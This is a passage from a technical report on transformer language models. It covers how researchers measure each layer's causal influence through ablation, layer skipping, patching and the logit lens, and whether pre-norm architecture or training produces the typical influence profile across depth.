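# Are the causal roles of transformer layers fixed by the architecture or produced by training?

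## How a layer's influence is measured and what trained models show

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers, and nearly all large language models are transformers. The layers all have the same parts in the same arrangement and differ only in their numerical weights, which are random before training. After training, the layers do different things. When researchers switch off one layer at a time, the damage depends on how deep in the stack that layer sits. A plot of the damage against depth is the model's influence profile, and these profiles look similar across models of different sizes trained by different organisations.

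The similarity between the models' profiles has several possible sources. All these models share an architecture, the wiring that determines which part feeds which. They also share much of their training recipe, including similar text, the same objective of predicting the next token, and similar optimisers. Some features of a profile may be accidents of a single training run, and others may come from the method of measurement, since there is more than one way to switch off a layer and more than one way to score the result. Evidence that a pattern recurs from model to model therefore does not by itself show that the architecture causes it, because models with the same architecture nearly always have much else in common.

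### The transformer block

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Each layer in turn revises these vectors. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

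Each layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions through several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own way of weighting the positions it draws on. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on every position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it works on rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes sublayers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. In this report, a layer's write is whatever it adds to the stream.

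Most current models use the pre-norm design, in which the input to each sublayer passes through a normalisation step but the stream itself does not. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the computation of one such layer in four lines:

```
a(l)   = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
ĥ(l)   = h(l) + a(l)
m(l)   = MLP(Norm(ĥ(l)))
h(l+1) = ĥ(l) + m(l)
```

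Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the MLP output. Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. If the two additions go together, the whole layer reduces to

```
h(l+1) = h(l) + write(l),   where write(l) = a(l) + m(l)
```

and at the top of the stack the stream is simply the embedding plus the sum of all the writes. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that one layer adds will persist unless another layer actively deletes it, which a layer can do by writing the negative of what is already there.

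Because of this additive structure, a layer's write can affect the output in two ways. It has a direct effect because it is still part of the sum when the stream reaches the unembedding, and an indirect effect because later layers compute their own writes from a stream that contains it. In the usual kind of language model, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a layer's write at one token can affect the predictions at later tokens only through the attention sublayers of the layers above it.

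### Ways of measuring influence

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, either zeros or its average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. Layer skipping is the case where the component is a whole layer and the replacement is zero. In a pre-norm model, this sets h(s+1) = h(s) for the skipped layer s, so the residual stream passes through unchanged and every later layer runs as usual on what it receives.

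The experimenter then has to choose what to look at. One choice is the final prediction. A common yardstick is the KL divergence between the normal and the altered output, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they are identical. Csordás and colleagues instead used the length of the difference between the two probability vectors, because it gave clearer plots. The other choice is to look inside the model, at what happens to the writes of later layers. For a skipped layer s and a later layer l, their measure is

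```
relative change = ‖write(l) − write′(l)‖ / ‖write(l)‖
```

where write(l) comes from the normal run, write′(l) from the run with layer s missing, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l did exactly what it would have done anyway. A value of 1 means that its write changed by as much as its own original length. The calculation yields one number for each pair of layers at each token, and Csordás and colleagues kept the maximum over all tokens and prompts. They reasoned that some later layers might matter only rarely, when a problem calls for a deep computation, and an average would hide that.

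Two variants of this measure matter later. The first measures a layer's effect on later tokens. The experimenter picks a position in the text, skips the layer only at tokens up to that position, and records changes only at tokens after it. The second is a local version, which *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes more fully. The experimenter subtracts the stored write of layer s from the input to layer l alone and leaves all the layers in between as they were. This measures only the direct effect of layer s on layer l, while the ordinary measure also includes effects that pass through the layers in between.

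Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run of the same model on a different input. A well-known example is causal tracing, which uses three runs. In the first, the model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gives Paris a high probability. In the second, the experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", and the probability of Paris falls. The third run has the same noise, but one internal activation, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer, is restored to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of Paris in the third run minus its probability in the second. Causal tracing therefore measures how much restoring one component's activation repairs the noisy run, whereas skipping a component measures what the model loses without it.

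Csordás and colleagues also used a related method called residual erasure. They replaced the residual stream at a single token, after a given layer, with an average taken over many examples, and measured how much the answer changed. If erasing a token after some layer no longer changes the answer, any information the answer depends on from that token has already moved elsewhere.

The logit lens produces a provisional prediction after every layer without intervening on the model. It applies the model's own unembedding to the residual stream at that point, skipping the remaining layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. An implausible prediction may mean that the residual stream does not yet encode a prediction, or only that it encodes one in a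 form the unembedding cannot decode.

### A worked example

A toy model with two layers, no normalisation, and a single number in place of the vector shows how these measures can differ. The stream starts at h = 1. Layer 1 adds 0.5h to the stream, and layer 2 adds 0.2h².

| Run | Start | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| Layer 1 skipped | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
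| Corrupted input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted input, layer 1's write restored | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

In the normal run, layer 1 raises the stream from 1 to 1.5 and layer 2 adds 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.45. With layer 1 skipped, layer 2 receives 1 and adds only 0.2, so the output drops by 0.75. Layer 1's missing write directly accounts for 0.5 of this drop. The other 0.25 comes through layer 2, whose write shrinks from 0.45 to 0.2, a relative change of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56.

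Skipping layer 2 instead causes a loss of 0.45, all of it direct, since no layer comes after it. The two losses add up to 1.2, although the two layers together contributed only 0.95. The extra 0.25 depends on both layers being present, so it is counted in both losses. An influence profile therefore doesn't divide the model's work into separate shares for each layer.

The last two rows of the table imitate causal tracing, using the output in place of the probability of the right answer. Restoring layer 1's write to the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.55, compared with 0.75 from skipping the layer. The two results differ because layer 2 squares the stream, so the effect of layer 1's write depends on what else the stream contains. The word "indirect" can mislead, because it covers everything that flows through the restored component, including the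 0.5 of the 0.55 that goes straight to the output.

A third layer that writes 0.1h illustrates the local measure. It normally receives 1.95 and writes 0.195. If the experimenter skips layer 1 and lets layer 2 respond to the change, layer 3 receives 1.2 and writes 0.12, a relative change of about 0.38. For the local measure, the experimenter subtracts only layer 1's own 0.5 from layer 3's input, so layer 3 receives 1.45 and writes 0.145, a relative change of about 0.26. The first change is larger because it includes the influence that layer 1 has through layer 2.

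### Sensitive ends and a robust middle

Published results show at least three patterns across the depth of transformers. Removing the first or last layers does heavy damage, a long stretch of middle layers tolerates removal, and a division near the halfway point separates layers that feed later computation from layers that mostly adjust the current prediction. A single curve of output damage can show the first two patterns, but the third requires other measurements. A model can have either of the last two patterns without the other.

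The standard reference for the end and middle layers is *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024). They tested every layer of four models from OpenAI's GPT-2 series, with 12 to 48 layers, and four from Pythia, a family released for research, with 24 or 32 layers. They either deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, then ran each altered model on a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They measured the KL divergence from the normal output, the share of positions where the top prediction stayed the same, and the change in entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

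In all of these models, interfering with the first layer made the predictions nearly uninformative, with very high entropy. Changes to the other layers did much less damage. Lad and colleagues report that deletions and swaps left 72 to 95 per cent of the original top-1 accuracy without any retraining, though this range almost certainly excludes the first layer. Models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle did less harm than deleting one of them, and Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations can run in either order.

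They suggest that the first layer is more like an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. The argument is strongest for Pythia, where each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input. The first MLP can therefore depend only on the current token, because attention has not yet added information from other tokens. Removing the first layer gives all the later layers a kind of vector that they never received in training.

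Even within this one study, the evidence for sensitivity is weaker at the end of the network than at the start. Swapping the final two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact.

Studies disagree about which layers are most redundant. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removes single layers from an 80-layer pre-norm model and measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing one of the first layers pushed perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, the damage rose with depth, and the paper concludes that the shallower layers are the redundant ones. The literature on pruning, which removes layers from models to reduce the compute they need, has more often found the opposite. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision transformers, lists reports of greater redundancy in middle-to-late layers across Llama,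 Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek. The conflict may be partly due to the scale of the charts, since damage that grows steadily with depth can look flat on an axis that extends to 10,000. But the disagreement is still substantial, because the two accounts imply removing different layers first.

Early layers also appear critical when researchers remove components from several layers at once. Falcon-H1 is a hybrid model that combines attention with state-space components (SSMs), a different mechanism for carrying information along a sequence. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports what happens when all components of one type are switched off within a third of the stack. The intact model scored 0.568 on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing scores about 0.25. It scored 0.255 without its early SSMs and 0.538 without its late SSMs. Removing attention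 produced a similar gradient. The paper also singles out middle-layer attention as critical for mathematics, because removing it reduced the GSM8K score to zero. The evidence for singling it out is weaker than it seems, since the score was only 0.040 without early attention and 0.020 without early SSMs.

One small model seems to break the rule that middle layers are robust to removal. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the most critical of SmolLM2-135M's 30 layers are layers 8 to 11, and that removing layer 11 raises perplexity by more than 63,000 per cent. Removing layer 12, 14 or 17 has little effect. The same table gives an effect of exactly zero for the first and last layers. The zero for the first layer contradicts every other result here and looks more like a failed or missing measurement than a finding, so the rest of the profile is somewhat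 suspect too. If the spike at layer 11 is real, it shows that a single layer well inside the stack can become indispensable in one particular model.

### A division between the halves

Damage to the output shows how much a model depends on a layer, but not what the layer does. Csordás and colleagues investigated what layers do. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 80-layer model, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose mathematics because earlier studies had found that models were generally robust to layer removal except on mathematical tasks. Mathematics should also be the task most likely to require a model to build one result on another.

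They first compared the size of each layer's write with that of the stream it joins, without intervening on the model. The stream's length grows quickly with depth, while the writes grow more slowly. The relative size of the writes stays fairly consistent through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and recovers only in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues found that the output of the MLP sublayers grows with depth and peaks near the end. Both findings can hold because Lad and colleagues plotted absolute length, and a write can get longer from layer to layer while making up a shrinking share of a stream that grows faster.

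The direction of the writes changes at the same depth. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each write and the stream. They interpret a positive value, where the write points the same way as the stream, as strengthening existing features; a negative value, where it points against the stream, as erasing them; and zero, where the two are perpendicular, as adding new ones. The similarity is near zero in the first layer, positive for a short stretch after it, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it turns positive, and the later layers mostly strengthen existing features. They caution that models probably pack many features into overlapping directions, so a write that erases one feature while adding another will show only the erasure.

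The skipping experiments then tested whether later layers use these writes. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the writes of many layers above it, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The difference was starker for future tokens. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier tokens had almost no effect on the computation at later ones, apart from a few special layers at the very top.

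Skipping these second-half layers still changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping early ones did, but it had little effect on predictions at future tokens. In terms of the toy example, layers in the second half have a large direct part and a small part that passes through other layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that they do "mostly independent, but important, computations", meaning that each adjusts the probabilities for the next token and few depend on what the others have just computed.

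The logit lens also supports this account. Provisional predictions from the first half of the model are not much like the final one. From around the same middle depth, their KL divergence from the final prediction begins to fall, and their five most likely tokens begin to match the final five. Researchers now use "effective depth" for the point at which a model, by some stated measure, moves from building features to refining its prediction. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same measures to the Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K and the commonsense test HellaSwag.

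In Llama 3.1 70B, measures of size, direction, effect on later layers and readability all change at about the same depth. They are not fully independent, since all describe the same residual stream in the same model and two use the same runs with layers skipped. Still, it would be odd for them to shift together if nothing in the model changed there.

The location of the division also does not seem to depend on how hard the problem is. If a model solved a three-step problem by doing the steps in successive layers, harder problems should rely more on later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues condensed each profile into a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect on later layers at future tokens. They computed it for MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions chain together a known number of facts, using 20 examples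 at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. Residual erasure on a simple arithmetic prompt gave a consistent result. Every token in the problem, including those for later steps of the calculation, mattered until about the middle of the model, and none mattered much after that.

The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same profile, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed a milder form of it. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also had little effect on future tokens, but the early layers seemed to work independently too, adding information to the stream without building on one another across the text. The model began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40, and a single layer did most of the combining. The paper is a case study of Llama and Qwen models, and other model types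 may behave differently.

Some evidence comes from models of protein sequences, which have the same basic architecture but are not trained on human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same skipping measure for several families of these models. Skipping early layers typically changed later computation more than skipping late layers did, even in a 35-million-parameter version of ESM2. In the 15-billion-parameter version, a large share of the second half had little effect on later computation. ESM3 was a partial exception, with weak effects in the first half as well. The models that predict in any order, rather than strictly left to right, also had a second region of weak effects among the early layers, which the Llama profile lacks. A weak late region evidently does not depend on training on human language, but the position of the other low-effect region seems to vary with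 the kind of model.

The two main studies appear to conflict, but they summarize a layer's influence differently. Lad and colleagues found that most layers can be removed with modest harm to the prediction, averaged over a million tokens of ordinary text. Csordás and colleagues found that nearly every layer matters for the current token, based on the maximum effect over the tokens of ten maths problems. A layer that is dispensable at most tokens and vital at a few would produce both results. How much of the pattern depends on such measurement choices is a separate question.

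### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues went beyond the damage curve and proposed that a model's computation falls into four stages.

| Stage | Where in the stack | Proposed function | Main sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join pieces of words and names into whole units | Extreme sensitivity to deletion; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up features from context | Probes find more information, but the prediction hardly improves |
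| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear; the logit lens nears the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and candidates that no longer help | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

For the first stage, they measured how much of each head's attention goes to the previous five tokens and found that the share is highest in early layers. They also found a head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that gathers information from the pieces of a four-token word onto its last token. The evidence for the second stage relies more on other researchers' work, where probes (small classifiers that try to read a property off the stream) and patching experiments both show the strongest results in the early-to-middle layers. Their own logit-lens readings show that the provisional prediction barely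 moves toward the final one while this information accumulates.

Identifying the third and fourth stages depends on classifying individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron writes in a fixed direction, and multiplying that direction by the unembedding shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons make a small set of tokens much more likely and barely affect the others, while suppression neurons make a small set much less likely. Across 11 models, now including three from Microsoft's Phi series, prediction neurons first appeared around the midpoint, became most common roughly 85 per cent of the way up, and then gave way to suppression neurons. "Ensembling" refers to the idea that many such neurons contribute to predicting the next token, so that losing a few does little harm. In one test, probes were trained on neuron activity to tell whether the next token would be "-ing".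 Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron, and those that combined prediction neurons sometimes beat the model's own accuracy.

Deleting and swapping layers distinguishes the first and last stages, but it does not show where the second stage ends and the third begins, because deletion has little effect in either. That boundary comes from neuron counts and the logit lens, which are correlational. The best causal evidence for it comes from layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues on other models. The abstract of the first version, from 2024, described "four universal stages". The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), more cautiously presents the stages as a hypothesis observed across diverse model families, and it renames the last stage residual calibration.

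Models that share a sequence of stages still differ in other ways. The density of these specialised neurons in the Phi models is five to eight times that in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. In a comparison of the similarly sized GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, the attention sublayers in the second half of GPT-2 grew more alike and more redundant, while those in Pythia diverged. GPT-2 was the more robust family overall, and Lad and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and may encourage redundancy. It also runs attention and MLP in sequence, where Pythia runs them in parallel, and it has more layers for its size, so each deletion removes less of the model. The first reason concerns training and the other two concern architecture, and Lad and colleagues say that their study cannot separate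 them.

Csordás and colleagues also leave the cause of the division between the halves unresolved. They name the pretraining objective and the architecture as rival explanations for why models use a fixed depth whatever the problem, but training some small models from scratch did not settle the question. The answer matters to researchers who hope to make models reason by running the residual stream through the same layers repeatedly. They argue that this approach is fundamentally flawed if the objective is responsible, but may be the remedy if the architecture is.

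## The case that the architecture sets the pattern

Researchers who hold the architecture responsible usually point to where normalisation happens. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) make this claim most directly in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They observe that the deeper layers of modern language models contribute much less than the earlier ones, which they call the "curse of depth", and they identify pre-norm as the root cause. Nearly all current models are pre-norm, so on this account their influence profiles look alike because they share a design that weakens late layers, regardless of the text they are trained on.

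The strong version of this view is that the architecture determines the profile, so any successful training run of a pre-norm transformer should end with much the same one. The weak version is that the architecture makes some profiles easier to reach than others, while training determines how far a given model goes toward them. Sun and colleagues write as though the strong version were true, but most of the arguments for their position support only the weak one.

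### Residual networks and short paths

Transformers inherited their additive stream from residual networks, a design for image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer residual network, made of 54 blocks, and a 15-layer version of VGG to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. VGG is an older design in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any one layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image did modest harm.

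They explained the contrast by multiplying out the sum. With two blocks f1 and f2 and an input y0, the output is

```
y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))
```

The signal in a residual network can go through or around each block, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. VGG has only one route, so any deletion breaks it. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten of a residual network's 54 blocks, 2⁴⁴ routes remained and the error rate stayed around 20 per cent. Error also rose smoothly as they shuffled the blocks, much as it does when an ensemble loses members.

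Most of the learning ran through short routes too. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight, along routes of different lengths. Routes through 5 to 17 blocks carried almost all of the gradient, although they make up only 0.45 per cent of all routes. When the researchers trained only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, which excluded the long routes, the network's error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent when they trained all the blocks together.

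They also tested stochastic depth, a training method that drops random blocks at every step and so should train the remaining blocks to work without them. It made the network only slightly more resilient to deletion than ordinary training did, which suggests that the additive wiring was mainly responsible for the resilience.

However, counting routes doesn't explain why resilience should vary with depth. Every block lies on half of the routes, so the count alone would give every block the same influence. An explanation of why influence changes with depth has to consider the size of what each block adds.

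### From normalised inputs to shrinking writes

De and Smith (2020) make this argument in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, which studies residual networks at initialisation, when the weights are still random. Without normalisation, each block's output has the same variance as its input, so the variance of the residual stream doubles at every block, and the block's input and output contribute equally to it. With normalisation inside each block, the block's output has a variance of about 1 however large the stream has become.

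The same reasoning applies to a pre-norm transformer. Normalisation gives every layer an input of the same standard size, and before training the weights of every layer typically come from the same random distribution. The writes therefore have about equal variance, which can be set to 1, as can the variance of the embedding. Random weights with a mean of zero also make each write uncorrelated with the stream it joins, so the variances add:

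```
Var(h(1))    = 1
Var(h(l+1))  = Var(h(l)) + Var(write(l)) = Var(h(l)) + 1
Var(h(l))    = l
size of write(l) relative to h(l) = √(1/l) = 1/√l
```

The last line takes a square root because length is proportional to the square root of variance. Counting attention and MLP as separate writes changes the numbers but not the shape of the curve. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves the corresponding result for transformers, that at initialisation the scale of the stream grows linearly with depth under pre-norm. Under post-norm, the original design, the scale stays constant because each addition is followed by normalisation of the stream itself.

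| Layer l | Variance of the incoming stream | Relative size of the layer's write | Relative change in the outgoing stream if the layer is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.125 | 0.12 |

The relative size of a write halves each time the depth quadruples. The values in the last column are slightly smaller because they compare the missing write with a stream that normally includes it, which gives 1/√(l+1).

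This affects the output through the layers' indirect effects. Their direct effects are equal, because all the writes have the same absolute length and layer 64 therefore contributes as much to the final sum as layer 1. Suppose that every layer is a random linear map of its normalised input. The layers above a skipped layer then enlarge the change caused by skipping it in the same proportion as they enlarge the rest of the stream, so the change keeps its relative size up to the output. Skipping layer 1 changes the final stream by about 71 per cent of its length, and skipping layer 64 by about 12 per cent. Real layers are not linear, but this shows how equal writes could still produce a declining influence profile.

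Normalisation also weakens a later layer's response to any fixed change in the stream. To bring its input to standard size, layer l divides the stream by its spread σ, which is √l in this model. A change of length 1 in the stream therefore reaches layer 64 as a change of only 1/8. In terms of derivatives,

```
∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + (layer's response to its normalised input) × (roughly 1/σ)
```

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. As σ grows the other term shrinks, and the layer passes changes from below on to the layers above almost untouched. This is what researchers mean when they say that deep blocks approach the identity. It doesn't make such a block useless. A write that is small beside the stream can still alter the prediction if it points in a direction to which the unembedding gives a lot of weight, and Csordás and colleagues found late layers of this kind,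 important for the current token but with little effect on one another.

De and Smith tested their account by replacing normalisation with SkipInit, which multiplies each block's output by a single learnable number. When that number started at 1/√d in a network of d blocks, thousand-layer networks trained to 94.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.6 per cent of the normalised version. When it started at 1, even 100-layer networks failed to train. Shrinking each block's output relative to the stream was therefore enough to make very deep networks trainable, and De and Smith regard the bias towards the identity as the main benefit of normalisation. Their claim concerns initialisation and early training, and the multiplier can grow afterwards.

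### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues treat the same bias as a defect and extend it to trained language models. Their formal argument assumes that the stream and the weights at every layer are independent of each other and normally distributed with mean zero. Writing σ(l)² for the variance of the stream entering layer l, they derive, up to constant factors,

```
σ(l)² = σ(1)² × ∏ (1 + 1/σ(k))      over all layers k below l
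```

and conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their theorem then puts a ceiling on how strongly the output y of the stack can respond to a change in its input x:

```
‖∂y/∂x‖ ≤ ∏ (1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)²)      over all layers l
```

A and B depend on the network's dimensions and the size of its weights. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays below a fixed number at any depth. Sun and colleagues infer from this that very deep layers must behave almost like identity maps. If the variance grows only linearly, the product keeps growing with depth, so it doesn't follow that the contribution of additional layers is limited in this way.

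The argument therefore depends on exponential growth, but the proof establishes that only as an upper limit. With its constants held fixed, the proof's formula gives quadratic growth, because each layer adds about σ to the variance σ² and so raises σ by about one half. Even quadratic growth depends on a correlation between each write and the stream, which independent weights with mean zero would not produce. Without that correlation, the variance grows linearly, as in De and Smith's derivation.

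A more serious difficulty is that the stream cannot grow exponentially while the writes shrink toward zero relative to it. If all layers have weights of similar size, normalising the inputs limits the length of any write, so the stream can lengthen by at most a constant amount per layer. The stream can grow exponentially only if the writes do too, and then each write remains at least a fixed fraction of the stream. The quantity A, which the theorem holds constant, would then have to grow along with σ.

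The measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. Sun and colleagues tracked the variance of each layer's output while training a 12-layer, 130-million-parameter model. The variance stayed fairly stable in the shallow layers, but after about 2,000 steps it rose steeply in the deep ones, reaching 175 in the last. Starting with smaller MLP weights didn't prevent the rise. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which the variance grows linearly at initialisation and exponentially once training updates amplify it.

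That sequence suggests that design and training both contribute. Pre-norm lets the residual stream grow, whereas post-norm keeps its size constant. But only the weights change between step 0 and step 10,000. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also finds that, during training, the stream's variance builds up with depth in models of several depths, while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grows only moderately. One possible explanation is that the outputs trained layers add to the stream point partly in the same direction. Aligned outputs add their full lengths, while uncorrelated ones add only their variances, so alignment makes the stream grow faster. Random weights would not produce this alignment.

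Sun and colleagues removed single layers from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B and tested each altered model on MMLU. For many layers beyond the eighteenth, removal lowered the score only slightly. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing late layers substantially lowered scores on a reading-comprehension test, while removing early ones had relatively little effect. BERT also differs from the other three in its training objective and data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of normalisation.

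They trained two 130-million-parameter models from scratch that differed only in where normalisation took place, and tested them on ARC-e, a set of easy school science questions. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed with negligible loss. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable but the later ones mattered. This is their best evidence for an architectural cause, because the training recipe stayed the same while the layers that mattered changed. The two models were also about equally good, with perplexities of 26.73 and 26.95. But the comparison used only one small model of each kind, and it would be hard to repeat at a larger size with the same recipe. When Sun and colleagues trained post-norm models with 250 million parameters or more, training failed, with perplexity ending above 1,300.

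### Asymmetries in any stack

Some differences between layers don't depend on normalisation. In any stack, only the first layer reads raw embeddings, and only the last writes to the output with no other layer in between. Later layers also have fewer successors: in an 80-layer model, layer 1 can influence 79 later layers, layer 40 can influence 40, and layer 80 can influence none. The last layer also cannot affect predictions at later tokens, because no attention follows it. Any measure that sums a layer's effects on its successors will tend to fall with depth, even if all the layers do equally important work.

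This counting effect explains only part of the published pattern, because when Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer, the effect on each later layer was also weak.

The first layer's position seems to matter more than the size of its write. In the derivation, relative write size falls only from 1 at layer 1 to 0.71 at layer 2, but removing the first layer does catastrophic damage while removing the second does modest damage. This difference more likely arises because the later layers never trained on a stream without the first layer's write. That explanation requires training as well as position, because an untrained transformer has the same wiring but makes no useful predictions for the removal to damage.

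Position might also explain why the relative size of writes rises again in the last few layers, although it should be lowest there according to the derivation. A layer with few layers after it can change the stream a lot without disturbing much later computation. This is a guess, though, and the variance argument doesn't support it.

### Does training have to accept the decline?

The 1/√l curve describes an untrained network. Csordás and colleagues note that training can offset the decline by enlarging the weights of later layers, but that most training recipes discourage this with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The architecture and weight decay therefore both favour the decline, and their effects are hard to separate by surveying existing models.

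The architecture makes it hard for layers to have equal influence if each one writes a large amount relative to the stream, but if the amount is modest, later layers don't need to compensate much. Suppose every layer in an 80-layer model writes a quarter of the length of the stream it receives, in a direction perpendicular to it. The variance of the stream then grows by a factor of 1.0625 per layer, or about 128 over the whole stack. This is a factor of about 11 in length, so the last layer would need to write roughly 11 times as much as the first. If every layer instead matched the full length of the stream, the variance would double at each layer, as in De and Smith's networks without normalisation.

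Models can also grow their writes in a way that may avoid the penalty on large weights. The normalisation step usually multiplies its result by a learned gain, γ, which can make a layer's input larger. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* that after L unit-length writes, a new layer needs a write of length about √L to be able to overwrite the stream. Because the weights are regularised, they think γ probably supplies the extra size. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) had already argued that the ensemble behaviour of residual networks changes dynamically, typically through the multiplicative factor of batch normalisation.

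*LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that γ grows and changes direction with depth across 16 pretrained language models from nine families. The paper interprets this as a code for the layer's position that emerges in training, and disputes the usual view that the stream's growth is a pathology to suppress. The growth of γ alone doesn't show that the models use it as a position code. The 16 models include both pre-norm and post-norm designs, so the pattern is not peculiar to pre-norm. If later layers are adjusting their gains to suit a growing stream, the stream's size is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

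The derived 1/√l curve also has the wrong shape. In an 80-layer model, relative write size would fall from 1 at the first layer to 0.16 at layer 40, and then only to 0.11 at layer 80. The curve has no break at any depth and falls by only about 1 per cent between layers 40 and 41, whereas the sharp drop in Llama 3.1 70B comes near the middle.

Someone who favours an architectural explanation could reply that a gradual pressure can produce a sharp boundary between layers. If a model must both build reusable features and refine a prediction, and features are more useful when many later layers can use them, training might place nearly all the feature-building before some boundary. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is the weak version of the architectural claim, in which the architecture makes early layers the better place for reusable work and training determines what that work is and where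 it stops.

Differences between the profiles of pre-norm models are also a problem for the strong version. Like Sun and colleagues, *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* criticizes pre-norm and blames it for the poor returns from adding layers. Yet in its own 80-layer pre-norm model, the redundant layers were shallow rather than deep. Pre-norm alone cannot explain both that result and a model in which the late layers are redundant.

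Sun and colleagues report another counterexample in their own appendix. They removed layers from Qwen 2.5-VL-7B, a model with a vision encoder for images and a language decoder for text, and tested it on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images. The decoder's deeper layers again mattered less than its earlier ones, but the encoder's layers were all about equally important. The encoder also uses pre-norm blocks, so normalising before each sublayer is not enough to produce the pattern. The two parts differ in other architectural ways, since image patches can attend in every direction and text tokens only backwards. They also differ in data and training, and removing layers from the finished model cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

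## The case that training creates the pattern

A newly initialised transformer has all its layers, its residual stream and its normalisation steps, but it predicts nothing useful. People who credit training with the influence profile argue from this that the architecture allows later layers to build on what earlier layers wrote, while training determines whether they do. The most direct evidence comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. They measured how much layers depend on one another at the start of training and again at later checkpoints of the same models.

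### What layers compute only together

Let g_l(h) stand for what layer l writes when it receives the stream h. Running layer i and then layer j gives

```
output = h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))
```

The last term is layer j's write. Without layer i, layer j would have received h and written g_j(h). Kim and Lim take the difference as the part of the computation that needs both layers:

```
U(i,j) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)
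```

If layer j writes the same thing whether or not layer i has run, this measure is zero, and the two layers work independently even though one comes after the other.

In the toy model from the first section, the joint part is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, or about 0.56 of layer 2's actual write. The same 0.25 was included in the loss from skipping each layer.

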